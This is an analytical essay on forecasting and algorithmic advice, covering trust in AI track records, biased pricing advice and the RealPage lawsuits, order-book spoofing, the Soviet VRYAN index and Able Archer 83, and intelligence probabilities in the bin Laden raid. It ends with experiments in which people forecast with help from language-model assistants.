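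When a record contained mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share of people who counted on another success rose by 61 percentage points if the record was a human forecaster's, 56 if it was an AI's and 30 if it was a die's. The difference between the human and AI figures was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler test. People tended to expect a failure after a run of successes from a die, but showed little sign of this with the human or the AI.

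The large reactions to AI and human track records need not mean that people read too much into them, because participants had to answer yes or no, and a chance slightly above 50% is enough to justify a yes. If half of all forecasters are right 55% of the time and the other half 45%, a forecaster who has been right six times out of eight has a 52% chance of being right the next time, up from 50% without that record.

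Their weaker reaction to dice is harder to justify. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, six successes in eight suggest a low threshold and make the chance of another success about 70%. The dice record was therefore probably the most informative, even though people reacted to it least.

Afterwards, participants could choose an AI's or a person's record for one more round. About 80% of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, as did most of those who had seen human records. Only 47% to 65% of those who had seen AI records did so. These choices do not measure trust in AI forecasts, because participants earned the bonus for judging the record correctly and could earn it by correctly expecting the AI to fail.

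### Why the results differ

People may judge how accurate each source is likely to be at a particular task, since a general liking or distrust of algorithms cannot explain all these results. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, a laboratory study of financial forecasts, supports this explanation. Participants had similar attitudes to uncertainty whether the analyst was a human or a machine, but they were more optimistic about the machine's accuracy, and this optimism predicted greater trust.

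The students in Osaka bought forecasts based only on price charts, and that kind of forecasting seems well suited to an algorithm. The American investors read a forecast that depended on whether the economy would avoid a recession, and their alternative to AI was human analysts at a famous bank. The investors rated AI about as capable as those analysts but slightly less trustworthy.

The results also depend on what the researchers measured. A student might pay for an algorithm's forecast out of curiosity, while an investor who reads a free forecast only has to decide whether to believe it. Hanaki and colleagues suspected that curiosity played a part and tried to reduce its influence in their second experiment, where initial offers were lower. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

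### Inflated advice in a price war

When rivals receive advice, each has to consider what the others will do with it. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, studied this in two games. In the first, 107 people played firms competing on price. In each of ten rounds, the computer formed new groups of three, and each player chose a price between 10 and 100. The player with the lowest price earned that amount and the others earned nothing. Players who tied for lowest shared it.

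Some players received a recommended price, which averaged 55. If all three charged 55, each would earn 18.3. But a player who charged 54 would earn 54 and leave the others with nothing. Undercutting is profitable in the same way at every shared price above 10, so the only equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own price, is for all three to charge 10.

Some players received private recommendations, while others knew that everyone in their group saw the same one. Players with private recommendations set starting prices about seven points higher than those without advice, though the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. Shared recommendations did not raise starting prices. Players also abandoned shared recommendations faster, perhaps because they knew exactly what price to undercut.

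Prices in both advice groups then fell by about two points per round. The fitted curves level off at about 20 with private advice and 17 with shared advice. Players without advice averaged about 33 throughout, so the inflated advice did not keep prices high for long. Rebholz and colleagues attribute this average mainly to a few players who kept setting very high prices, apparently to invite cooperation.

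Players kept treating the recommendation as a ceiling even after they stopped following it. They priced above it only 3.6% of the time when it was private and 2.6% when it was shared. Because most prices were low, few would have exceeded the recommendation even if players had ignored it, so the researchers shuffled the recommendations between rounds for comparison. The rates rose to 10.8% and 6.1%, which means that players were still paying attention to the advice.

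The ceiling effect could come from anchoring or from strategy, since a player who expects rivals to stay at or below the recommendation has no reason to go above it. If strategy were the cause, the effect should be stronger when everyone sees the same figure, but it was stronger when the advice was private. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that people may trust personal advice more or feel that it belongs to them.

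### Biased advice about how much to produce

In the second game, 129 people played firms that chose quantities instead of prices. The same three players stayed together for 25 rounds. The market price was 100 minus their total output, and each unit cost 1 to make, so a firm's profit was

profit = own output × (99 − total output)

If the two rivals together produce R, a firm earns the most by producing (99 − R)/2. When all three do this, each produces 24.75, the equilibrium quantity. Each would earn more if all three cut output to 16.5, the collusive quantity.

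| Output | Market price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three produce 24.75 | 25.75 | 613 each |
| All three produce 16.5 | 50.50 | 817 each |
| One produces 33, the others 16.5 | 34.00 | 1,089 for the one, 545 for each of the others |

In the quantity game, cheating on the collusive arrangement raises a firm's profit by a third, whereas undercutting by one point in the price game nearly triples it. Firms that don't cheat still earn 545 in the quantity game, about 89% of the equilibrium profit, but earn nothing in the price game. Players who follow the biased advice therefore lose much less in the quantity game when a rival ignores it, and they learn less from each loss.

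From the second round on, the software calculated each firm's best response to its rivals' output in the previous round and added a little random noise. One group received this recommendation unchanged, one received it with 8.25 units subtracted, and one received the average of the recommendations for all three firms. A fourth group received no advice. The regression lines give approximate results for the final round.

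| Advice | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Private, biased downwards | 21.5 | 700 |
| Private, unbiased | 25 | 590 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27 | 450 |
| None | 28 | 430 |

Firms that received biased advice ended up producing significantly less than every other group and earning higher profits, although some of the profit comparisons relied on one-sided tests. If each firm produced 21.5 units, the market price would be about 35.5, 38% above the equilibrium price.

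The advice helps explain why output did not fall all the way to the collusive quantity of 16.5 units per firm. If all three firms produced that amount, the best response would be 33, and subtracting 8.25 would give a recommendation of 24.75. Ignoring the noise, the recommendation matches the firms' current output only when each produces 20.6 units and earns about 766. The players finished close to that level.

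The difference in payoffs is a good explanation for why the bias lasted in one game and faded in the other, but the experiments did not isolate it. The quantity game also had fixed groups, more rounds and advice that adapted to the players. A cleaner test would group players the same way in both games and run the same number of rounds.

In the quantity game, firms earned higher profits with biased advice than with accurate advice, at their customers' expense. A company that judged the software only by its own profits would have no reason to correct the bias.

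### The RealPage case

Rebholz and colleagues compare their experiments to the dispute over RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to lawsuits, the software used data from competing landlords and helped them raise rents together without negotiating with one another.

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in a filing of 15 October 2026. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, and the court did not decide who was right.

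Government cases have also produced settlements. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports that a Dallas property manager became the latest company to settle in a separate federal lawsuit in North Carolina. The District of Columbia has agreed to settle with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

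Settlements don't show whether the software raised rents, or by how much. But the quantity game suggests why such advice could have a lasting effect. A landlord who charges slightly more than a neighbour usually loses only some tenants, so following a high recommendation costs less than it did in the price game.

### Spoofing a price forecast

Traders can also attack a forecast directly by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel in order to give a false impression of supply or demand. Many price models use the order book, the list of open offers to buy and sell. A large number of sell orders suggests that the price may fall.

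A spoofer who wants to buy shares cheaply places a genuine buy order and a much larger fake sell order. Software that reads the order book then lowers the displayed chance of a price rise. Traders who rely on the display start selling, some of them to the spoofer, who then cancels the large order. The spoofer's main risk is that someone accepts that order first. The trick is like a landlord's bluff in a rental negotiation, but it can mislead everyone watching the market at once.

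Suppose price rises and falls are equally common, and a large sell order appears before 30% of falls and 15% of rises. The order's likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing one raises the estimated chance of a fall from 50% to 67%. If spoofers begin placing such orders before another 15% of both falls and rises, the orders will appear before 45% of falls and 30% of rises. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the correct estimate to 60%, but software trained on the old data still displays 67%.

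Traders could protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book, but then they would lose the genuine information in it. In computer simulations, spoofing made fewer traders rely on the order book, but some still did in most of the simulated markets, which left those markets open to manipulation.

Warning traders about manipulative robots may not make prices more accurate either. Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2018) found that telling people in experimental markets that they might be trading with robots did not, by itself, change how accurately the market priced the asset. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found the same, but Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) found that expecting robots reduced mispricing. None of these results shows how people would react to a spoofed probability on their own screens.

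### Professional traders

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned professional traders to work with or without a live probability. The people who bought forecasts in Osaka were students, and the American investors read a single forecast for the coming year. Professionals may behave differently. Hanaki and colleagues cite work by Logg and colleagues in which experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than other people did.

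A trial with professionals would need to measure profit after costs, because traders can lose money even when they act on well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose a share will either rise or fall by 1%, and buying and reselling it costs 0.15%. The trader gains 0.85% after a rise and loses 1.15% after a fall. Buying is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of a rise is above 57.5%, and a trader who buys at a readout of 55% would typically lose money.

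The trial would also have to vary how many traders see the readout. A trader who alone sees a 60% chance of a rise may be able to buy before the price changes, but if everyone sees it, their buying can push the price up at once and remove the expected gain. So a readout that makes money for ten traders in a trial could be worthless once a thousand have it.

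## The Soviet VRYAN index of relative power

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, began running a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. The model expressed Soviet strength as a single number, on a scale where the United States was always 100. Traders soon learn whether a price forecast was right, but no such attack had ever happened, so the KGB had no past cases to test the model against.

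The main public account of the VRYAN model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified it in 2015 with parts blacked out. VRYAN is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The same name, often shortened to RYAN, also refers to the KGB's worldwide search for signs of such an attack.

### From the "correlation of forces" to one number

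Soviet theorists judged their country's position by the "correlation of forces". Fischer (1997) explains in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, that this included social and historical trends as well as the military balance. Governments could influence those trends only slightly, and in the 1970s Soviet theorists believed the trends favoured them.

According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model. The model drew on a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what these elements were, but reported that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.

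About 200 KGB employees constantly entered new data into the database. State planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. Staff could calculate a new score at any time, and the Politburo reportedly received a monthly report.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
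| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; any lower and the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score, but it fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to one passage, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the preceding words, so it is unclear who made this claim. The Board also writes that the model apparently had no link to military plans, and that the Board found no evidence that the Politburo used the results to make contingency plans.

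### Why 45 was not a probability

A score of 45 meant that the model rated Soviet power at 45% of American power, not that there was a 45% chance of attack. The KGB's analysts connected the score to the risk of attack by assuming that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model could at best show how close the United States was to such superiority. It did not predict what an American president would do with it.

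Suppose the score implies a 90% chance that the United States has decisive superiority. If a country in that position has a 20% chance of attacking in a given year, the resulting risk of attack that year is 18%. If it has a 0.1% chance of attacking, the risk is 0.09%, which is 200 times smaller even though the score is the same.

There were good reasons to doubt the assumption. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union in those years. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, suggested in July 1981 that the Americans had another reason for seeking superiority. He told East Germany's security minister that they wanted to "declare 'checkmate' against us without starting a war", though he added "Maybe I am wrong", according to a record published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in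 Washington.

Soviet nuclear forces really were vulnerable. The Board cites American simulations, designed to approximate VRYAN, in which Soviet forces caught by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to meet their military objectives. But that would still be about 1,500 warheads, a strong reason for any president not to strike.

The score also depended on the weights. Suppose the model averaged two ratings, 80 for Soviet military power and 30 for the economy. The score would be 65, which is safe, if military power got 70% of the weight, but 45 if the economy did. Because the United States was fixed at 100, the score could fall without any Soviet decline. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 60 would drop to 45.

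Nobody could check the thresholds, because there were no past attacks to compare them with. A score of 40 was also not a probability, so it could not serve as a threshold for action like the one in the sales negotiation.

### Looking for signs of an attack

In 1981 Andropov made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the main task of the KGB's foreign intelligence service. In February 1983 headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a list of things to watch. The National Security Archive describes 20 tasks, covering evacuation plans for government leaders, bomb shelters, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Some signs, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack, but many would have been very poor evidence of one.

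The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a later, longer KGB list of 292 indicators, including the number of cars in the White House parking lot. The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, gives other examples, such as officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

Many of these things also happen in peacetime, so if people are told to look for them, somebody will find them. According to the Board, the London station reported a local campaign for blood donors because its instructions mentioned blood drives. In March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise. The station had taken the story from a British newspaper, but KGB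 reports usually left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could easily have mistaken it for secret intelligence.

The Board calls this a self-reinforcing cycle. Worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. Most of the London officers doubted that an attack was coming, but they forwarded whatever they could find without reporting their doubts.

Such a list can badly mislead. If each of 292 signs has a 5% chance of appearing in any two weeks of peace and a 10% chance when an attack is coming, about 15 will appear in a typical peaceful two-week period. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an analyst who treats the signs as independent and counts only those 15 will multiply the odds of an attack by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. This would turn odds of 1 to 10,000 into a 77% chance of an attack.

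But each of the other 277 signs failed to appear, which is slight evidence of peace, with a likelihood ratio of 90/95. Including them reverses the result, and the evidence as a whole makes an attack about 100 times less likely than before. The KGB required stations to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, which could have helped. But London often missed these reports, and praise went to the alarming items.

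It is unclear how any of this affected the index. The Board uses the name VRYAN for both the model and the search for signs. It writes that harmless news entered the database but does not explain whether news of a blood drive, for example, could change the score.

### How the United States could add to the alarm

Unlike a landlord who bluffs a tenant's software, the United States had nothing to gain from convincing Soviet leaders that it was about to attack. But it could make an attack look more likely without knowing what the KGB was counting.

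In April and May 1983 three US carrier groups practised for all-out war in the Pacific, and navy aircraft simulated a bombing run over a Soviet military site. The National Security Archive quotes an official American history of earlier operations near Soviet territory: "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." The Board found that American agencies had also used double agents to pass on material that the Soviets could have read as a sign of plans to strike first.

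From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

### The case that the war scare was real

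The Board based its view mainly on what Soviet forces did. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier Able Archer exercises. Air units stopped all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. The Board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

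The National Security Archive adds evidence from the Soviet side. The February 1983 instructions had warned that an attack might come under the guise of manoeuvres. Eight days after the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. A confidential military journal repeated this in February 1984, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as propaganda for the public. But the Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

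This is good evidence that Soviet commanders took precautions and that some leaders feared an American attack, but it shows much less about the index. The Board thought reliance on the model was "probably" a major factor in leaders' beliefs about a surprise attack. It suggested that a seemingly scientific number would have appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about their psychology.

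### The case that the danger has been overstated

Miles uses archives from other Warsaw Pact countries, whose intelligence services worked with the KGB. He argues that in November 1983 RYAN was still a research project. About a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The services were still arguing over which signs to include and did not settle the final list until 1986. (The University of Maryland's digital archive dates the KGB's catalogue of indicators to November 1984, also after the exercise.)

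East German and Czechoslovak reports treated Able Archer as a routine rehearsal. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Miles also points out that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes. According to the Board, however, the flight ban lasted until the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th.

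Much of the popular story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Researchers have not found a copy, and KGB officers then in Washington did not remember such a telegram.

The National Security Archive answers some of these points. Andropov was gravely ill and governed from his hospital bed, so Politburo minutes may not record the discussions that mattered. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. The Archive also notes that Soviet officers generally knew the exercise as part of a larger series, Autumn Forge, so their failure to remember the name "Able Archer" proves little. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, for instance, did not recognise the name but considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

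Both sides cite General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a nuclear strike. In the Archive's version of his remarks, he adds that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. These statements are compatible, since a commander can think an attack very unlikely and still raise the alert because the consequences of being wrong are so severe.

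Miles has the stronger case on whether the Soviet Union nearly launched a nuclear attack, and after the Archive's concession the two sides disagree less than their titles and headlines suggest. His evidence is less decisive about the index because it mostly concerns the system for spotting signs of an attack. The KGB could have been calculating relative power since 1979 while it was still designing that system.

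Fischer offers some support for this. He writes that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program developed several years earlier to prepare an estimate, which concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. But he cites a newspaper article, which may draw on the same source as the Board.

### Did Soviet leaders rely on the number?

The Politburo received a monthly report, but the Board wrote that the extent of VRYAN's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". Some senior officials doubted the whole approach. Miles quotes Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, who called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". A senior Communist Party official in Moscow noted that American warning computers had mistaken geese for Soviet missiles, and thought the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of its own scientists' systems.

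The timing also counts against a simple link between the score and leaders' fears. The Soviet Union's score was 45 in 1984, only five points above the critical level, so if leaders had followed the index closely, their alarm should have been near its peak. Yet by the middle of that year KGB officers sensed that Moscow's demands for reports had become a ritual. When the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend answered with an expletive. Leaders may have noticed that the expected attack had not come. The Board gives no score for November 1983, so nobody can compare the score with the alert during Able Archer.

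Fischer describes the 1981 estimate as "more of a long-range forecast than a storm warning" and the Politburo's response as a "full-scale hurricane alert". If the estimate did cause the response, Soviet leaders wrongly treated slow decline as a sign of imminent attack. But they had other reasons to be afraid. They remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and NATO was about to deploy missiles they believed could reach Moscow within minutes. They might have ordered the same search for signs of war without the KGB's model.

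Historians can use the surviving evidence to show how the KGB built its thresholds on an untested assumption and encouraged its officers to find support for that assumption. They cannot measure how much the index changed the risk of war, because no one can rerun 1983 without it. The peaceful outcome does not settle the question either. If the index had raised the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the crisis would still have had a 99% chance of ending without war.

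The most useful new evidence would be the monthly reports themselves, with their scores and any notes Politburo members wrote on them. If they survive, they are probably in the KGB's archives, which have never been generally open to scholars.

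## Numeric probabilities in national security decisions

In spring 2011, American intelligence officials suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to raid it. Unlike the KGB's VRYAN score, the numbers his advisers gave him were direct estimates of the probability he needed, that bin Laden was there, but they ranged widely.

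| Who gave the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team searching for him | 95% |
| Most of the others | about 80% |
| Michael Morell, deputy director of the CIA | 60% |
| A "red team" with orders to be sceptical | 30% or 40% |

These figures come from journalists' accounts, mainly Mark Bowden's. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) quotes Obama's complaint that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". He called the odds 50-50 and ordered the raid, in which American forces found and killed bin Laden. A single outcome cannot show whose estimate was best.

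### Turning a range into one number

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single estimate. Suppose a person wins a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two urns that look the same. One urn has 40% red marbles and the other has 80%. The chance of winning is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the chance were 60%. If the higher estimate is twice as believable, the chance to use is 67%.

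The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that Obama gave too much weight to the lowest estimates when he settled on 50%, even though the red team had deliberately slanted its figure.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how much weight each adviser deserves. Excluding the red team gives an average of 78%, while counting the two lowest estimates twice gives 62.5%. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that judging credibility is subjective, but they want analysts to make that judgment before briefing the president, who may barely know the people giving the estimates.

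Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts each start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst would have gone higher after hearing what the other knew. If the two discoveries are independent, applying both updates to the original odds gives 84%. Averaging was reasonable for Obama's advisers because, as Morell recalled, they were "all looking at the same things".

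### Saying how far the estimate might move

Intelligence reports usually attach "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to a judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this is the wrong information for deciding whether to act now or wait, because analysts might have low confidence in an estimate and still have no way to improve it. They think analysts should instead state the estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how much new information could change it within a given time.

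They illustrate this with three imaginary briefings, each putting the chance that bin Laden is present at 70%. To value the difference between the briefings, suppose that a raid gains 40 if he is there and loses 60 if he is not. The raid is then worth launching if the chance is above 60%, and at 70% its expected value is 10.

| Where the estimate could be in a month | Expected value of deciding then |
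|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 10 |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or zero (a 5% chance) | 15 |
| 100% (a 35% chance), still 70% (a 50% chance) or zero (a 15% chance) | 19 |

Waiting adds nothing in the first case, because no likely news would push the estimate below the threshold. It adds 5 in the second case and 9 in the third. The president would have to subtract from those gains the risk that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves. A label such as "medium confidence" does not show these differences.

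The possible future estimates in every row must average 70%, because analysts who expect new information to raise their estimate should raise it now.

### Kay's objection

The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities*, a book excerpt, that Friedman and Zeckhauser misunderstood Obama. Kay takes "50-50" to mean that Obama would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. Kay also quotes Obama's later remark that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information.

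Obama's public comments give this reading some support. NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, a 2014 radio report, includes a television interview from the week after the raid in which he called it "a 55-45 situation", explaining that "we could not say definitively that bin Laden was there". Since he gave the odds as 50-50 on another occasion, he was probably not reporting a careful estimate.

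But even if Kay is right about what Obama meant, a president still needs some idea of the odds. "We don't know" is equally true at 2% and at 90%, and Obama would hardly have ordered the raid at 2%. By going ahead, he implied that the chance was high enough to justify the risk. If he thought the raid was worth trying at 45%, he did not need to know whether the true figure was 50% or 69%. With the invented stakes above, though, that difference would have determined whether to order the raid.

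Kay's objection is stronger when applied to what a single number leaves out. Four advisers who all say 69% differ from four whose estimates average 69% after a serious disagreement, and a president would want to know why the second group disagreed. Friedman seems to have moved in this direction. The 2013 paper advises against giving a range, but the model briefing he described to NPR a year later includes one. It gives a 65% chance, adds that personal estimates run from 40% to 95%, and warns that after some nine months and 40 reviews the analysts are unlikely to do better.

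### Do numbers make officials rash?

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that a figure such as 67% "sounds really precise" and makes analysts seem to know more than they do. If so, leaders who are given numbers might take risks that they would avoid if given vaguer language.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested this on military officers and civilian officials at two American military colleges, and on people recruited online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read the risks in words and others in percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a Syrian compound and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could get them out alive if they were there. Participants then rated their support for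 acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when the risks were in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 at the National War College | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 at Air University | Hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online | All three | −0.45 |

Numeric probabilities did not make any group more willing to act. At Air University, they also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. At the War College, the only significant drop (−0.92) came in that same version of the rescue, so the evidence for officials is less consistent than the rescue averages suggest.

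People who read the words may also have pictured a safer mission than those who read the percentages. In the rescue, the percentage equivalent of an "unlikely" risk of harming civilians was 35%, but Friedman and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. The researchers did, however, show the people who read the words the order of the seven terms. Percentages also make it easy to multiply 65% by 80% and see that the rescue has only a 52% chance of succeeding.

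The results are good evidence against Pollack's worry in its simple form. They don't show that the extra caution was wise, because the scenarios had no right answer.

### Officials who produce their own numbers

Friedman and colleagues found a drawback when officials had to supply the probabilities. The War College group and another 1,561 people online judged how likely 35 statements were to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, and the gap online was 11%. Answers in percentages were also further from 50%. Among officials, they were 26 points away on average, compared with 19 for the phrases.

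The size of this gap depends partly on how one converts phrases into numbers. It shrank to 6% and 4% with the meanings from the earlier review. The more accurate half of participants showed no significant difference, so the problem may lie mainly with people who are careless or new to the task.

A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found severe overconfidence in 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials answered surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

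When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The next table compares the officials with online workers, who took one of the same surveys, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that used different questions.

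| Stated chance | Officials: actually true | Online workers: actually true | Good Judgment volunteers: actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its benefit.

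Under the invented stakes for the raid, a president who is told "90%" would expect an average gain of 30. If claims rated at 90% are true only 57% of the time, the raid would lose 3 on average.

The officials also tended to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. A leader who asks only "How likely is an attack?" may therefore get too high an answer. Asking the same analysts for the chance of an exercise or a bluff would expose the inconsistency.

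### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The text included a graph of those participants' results, and officials spent about two minutes on it. These officials' Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't see the text.

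This is a large improvement for two minutes of training, though the trained group would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. Nearly all the improvement came from moving answers closer to 50%. Officials could not learn from the text which of their beliefs were wrong, so it probably improved their calibration much more than their discrimination. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

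Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as closer to 60%, even when it comes from someone else. That advice goes too far for considered intelligence reports. The survey measured quick, private answers, and he cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. Shrinking those forecasts towards 50% would have made them less accurate. An agency needs its own record of past forecasts to know whether to move its estimates towards 50% or away from it.

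### When a language model supplies the number

A language model used in the discussion about Abbottabad would have worked from the same files as the advisers, but it might still have helped them reason about those files.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested such help on 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea and the rouble's exchange rate. Some could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster (someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments). Others got the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

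When the researchers asked the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants directly, the overconfident one was less accurate on every question. Its forecast of refugee arrivals was 471% too high, while the careful one's was 20% too high. Yet people who used either of them made smaller errors than the control group. (The table measures errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors.)

| | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
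|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median forecast | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the median without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The Bitcoin question asked for the network's "hash rate", a measure of computing power that runs to hundreds of millions in the units used. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. Those with the overconfident assistant typically gave answers 100,000 times higher, which happened to be much closer to the correct figure. With that question excluded, the careful assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence.

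Even a biased assistant may help a beginner by supplying a figure of roughly the right size. The last row, however, shows a risk for groups. Individual mistakes in different directions partly cancel out when a group takes its median, but if everyone consults the same biased assistant, their mistakes are in the same direction. On the five remaining questions, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their median.

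No group in the experiment worked without AI, so the gains are relative to people using a weak assistant. Participants also forecast quantities rather than probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether an overconfident assistant would make people's probabilities overconfident too.

No direct replication seems to have appeared since. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not establish why the assistants helped. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) followed 78 people in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. Some users adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and some went back and forth with it. Users weren't assigned these approaches, so the study can't show which works best.

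*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but weakened the wisdom of the crowd. According to the survey, discussion among AI models improves their forecasts if the models differ, but not if they are copies of one another. A government that wants several opinions would therefore gain little from asking one model several times.

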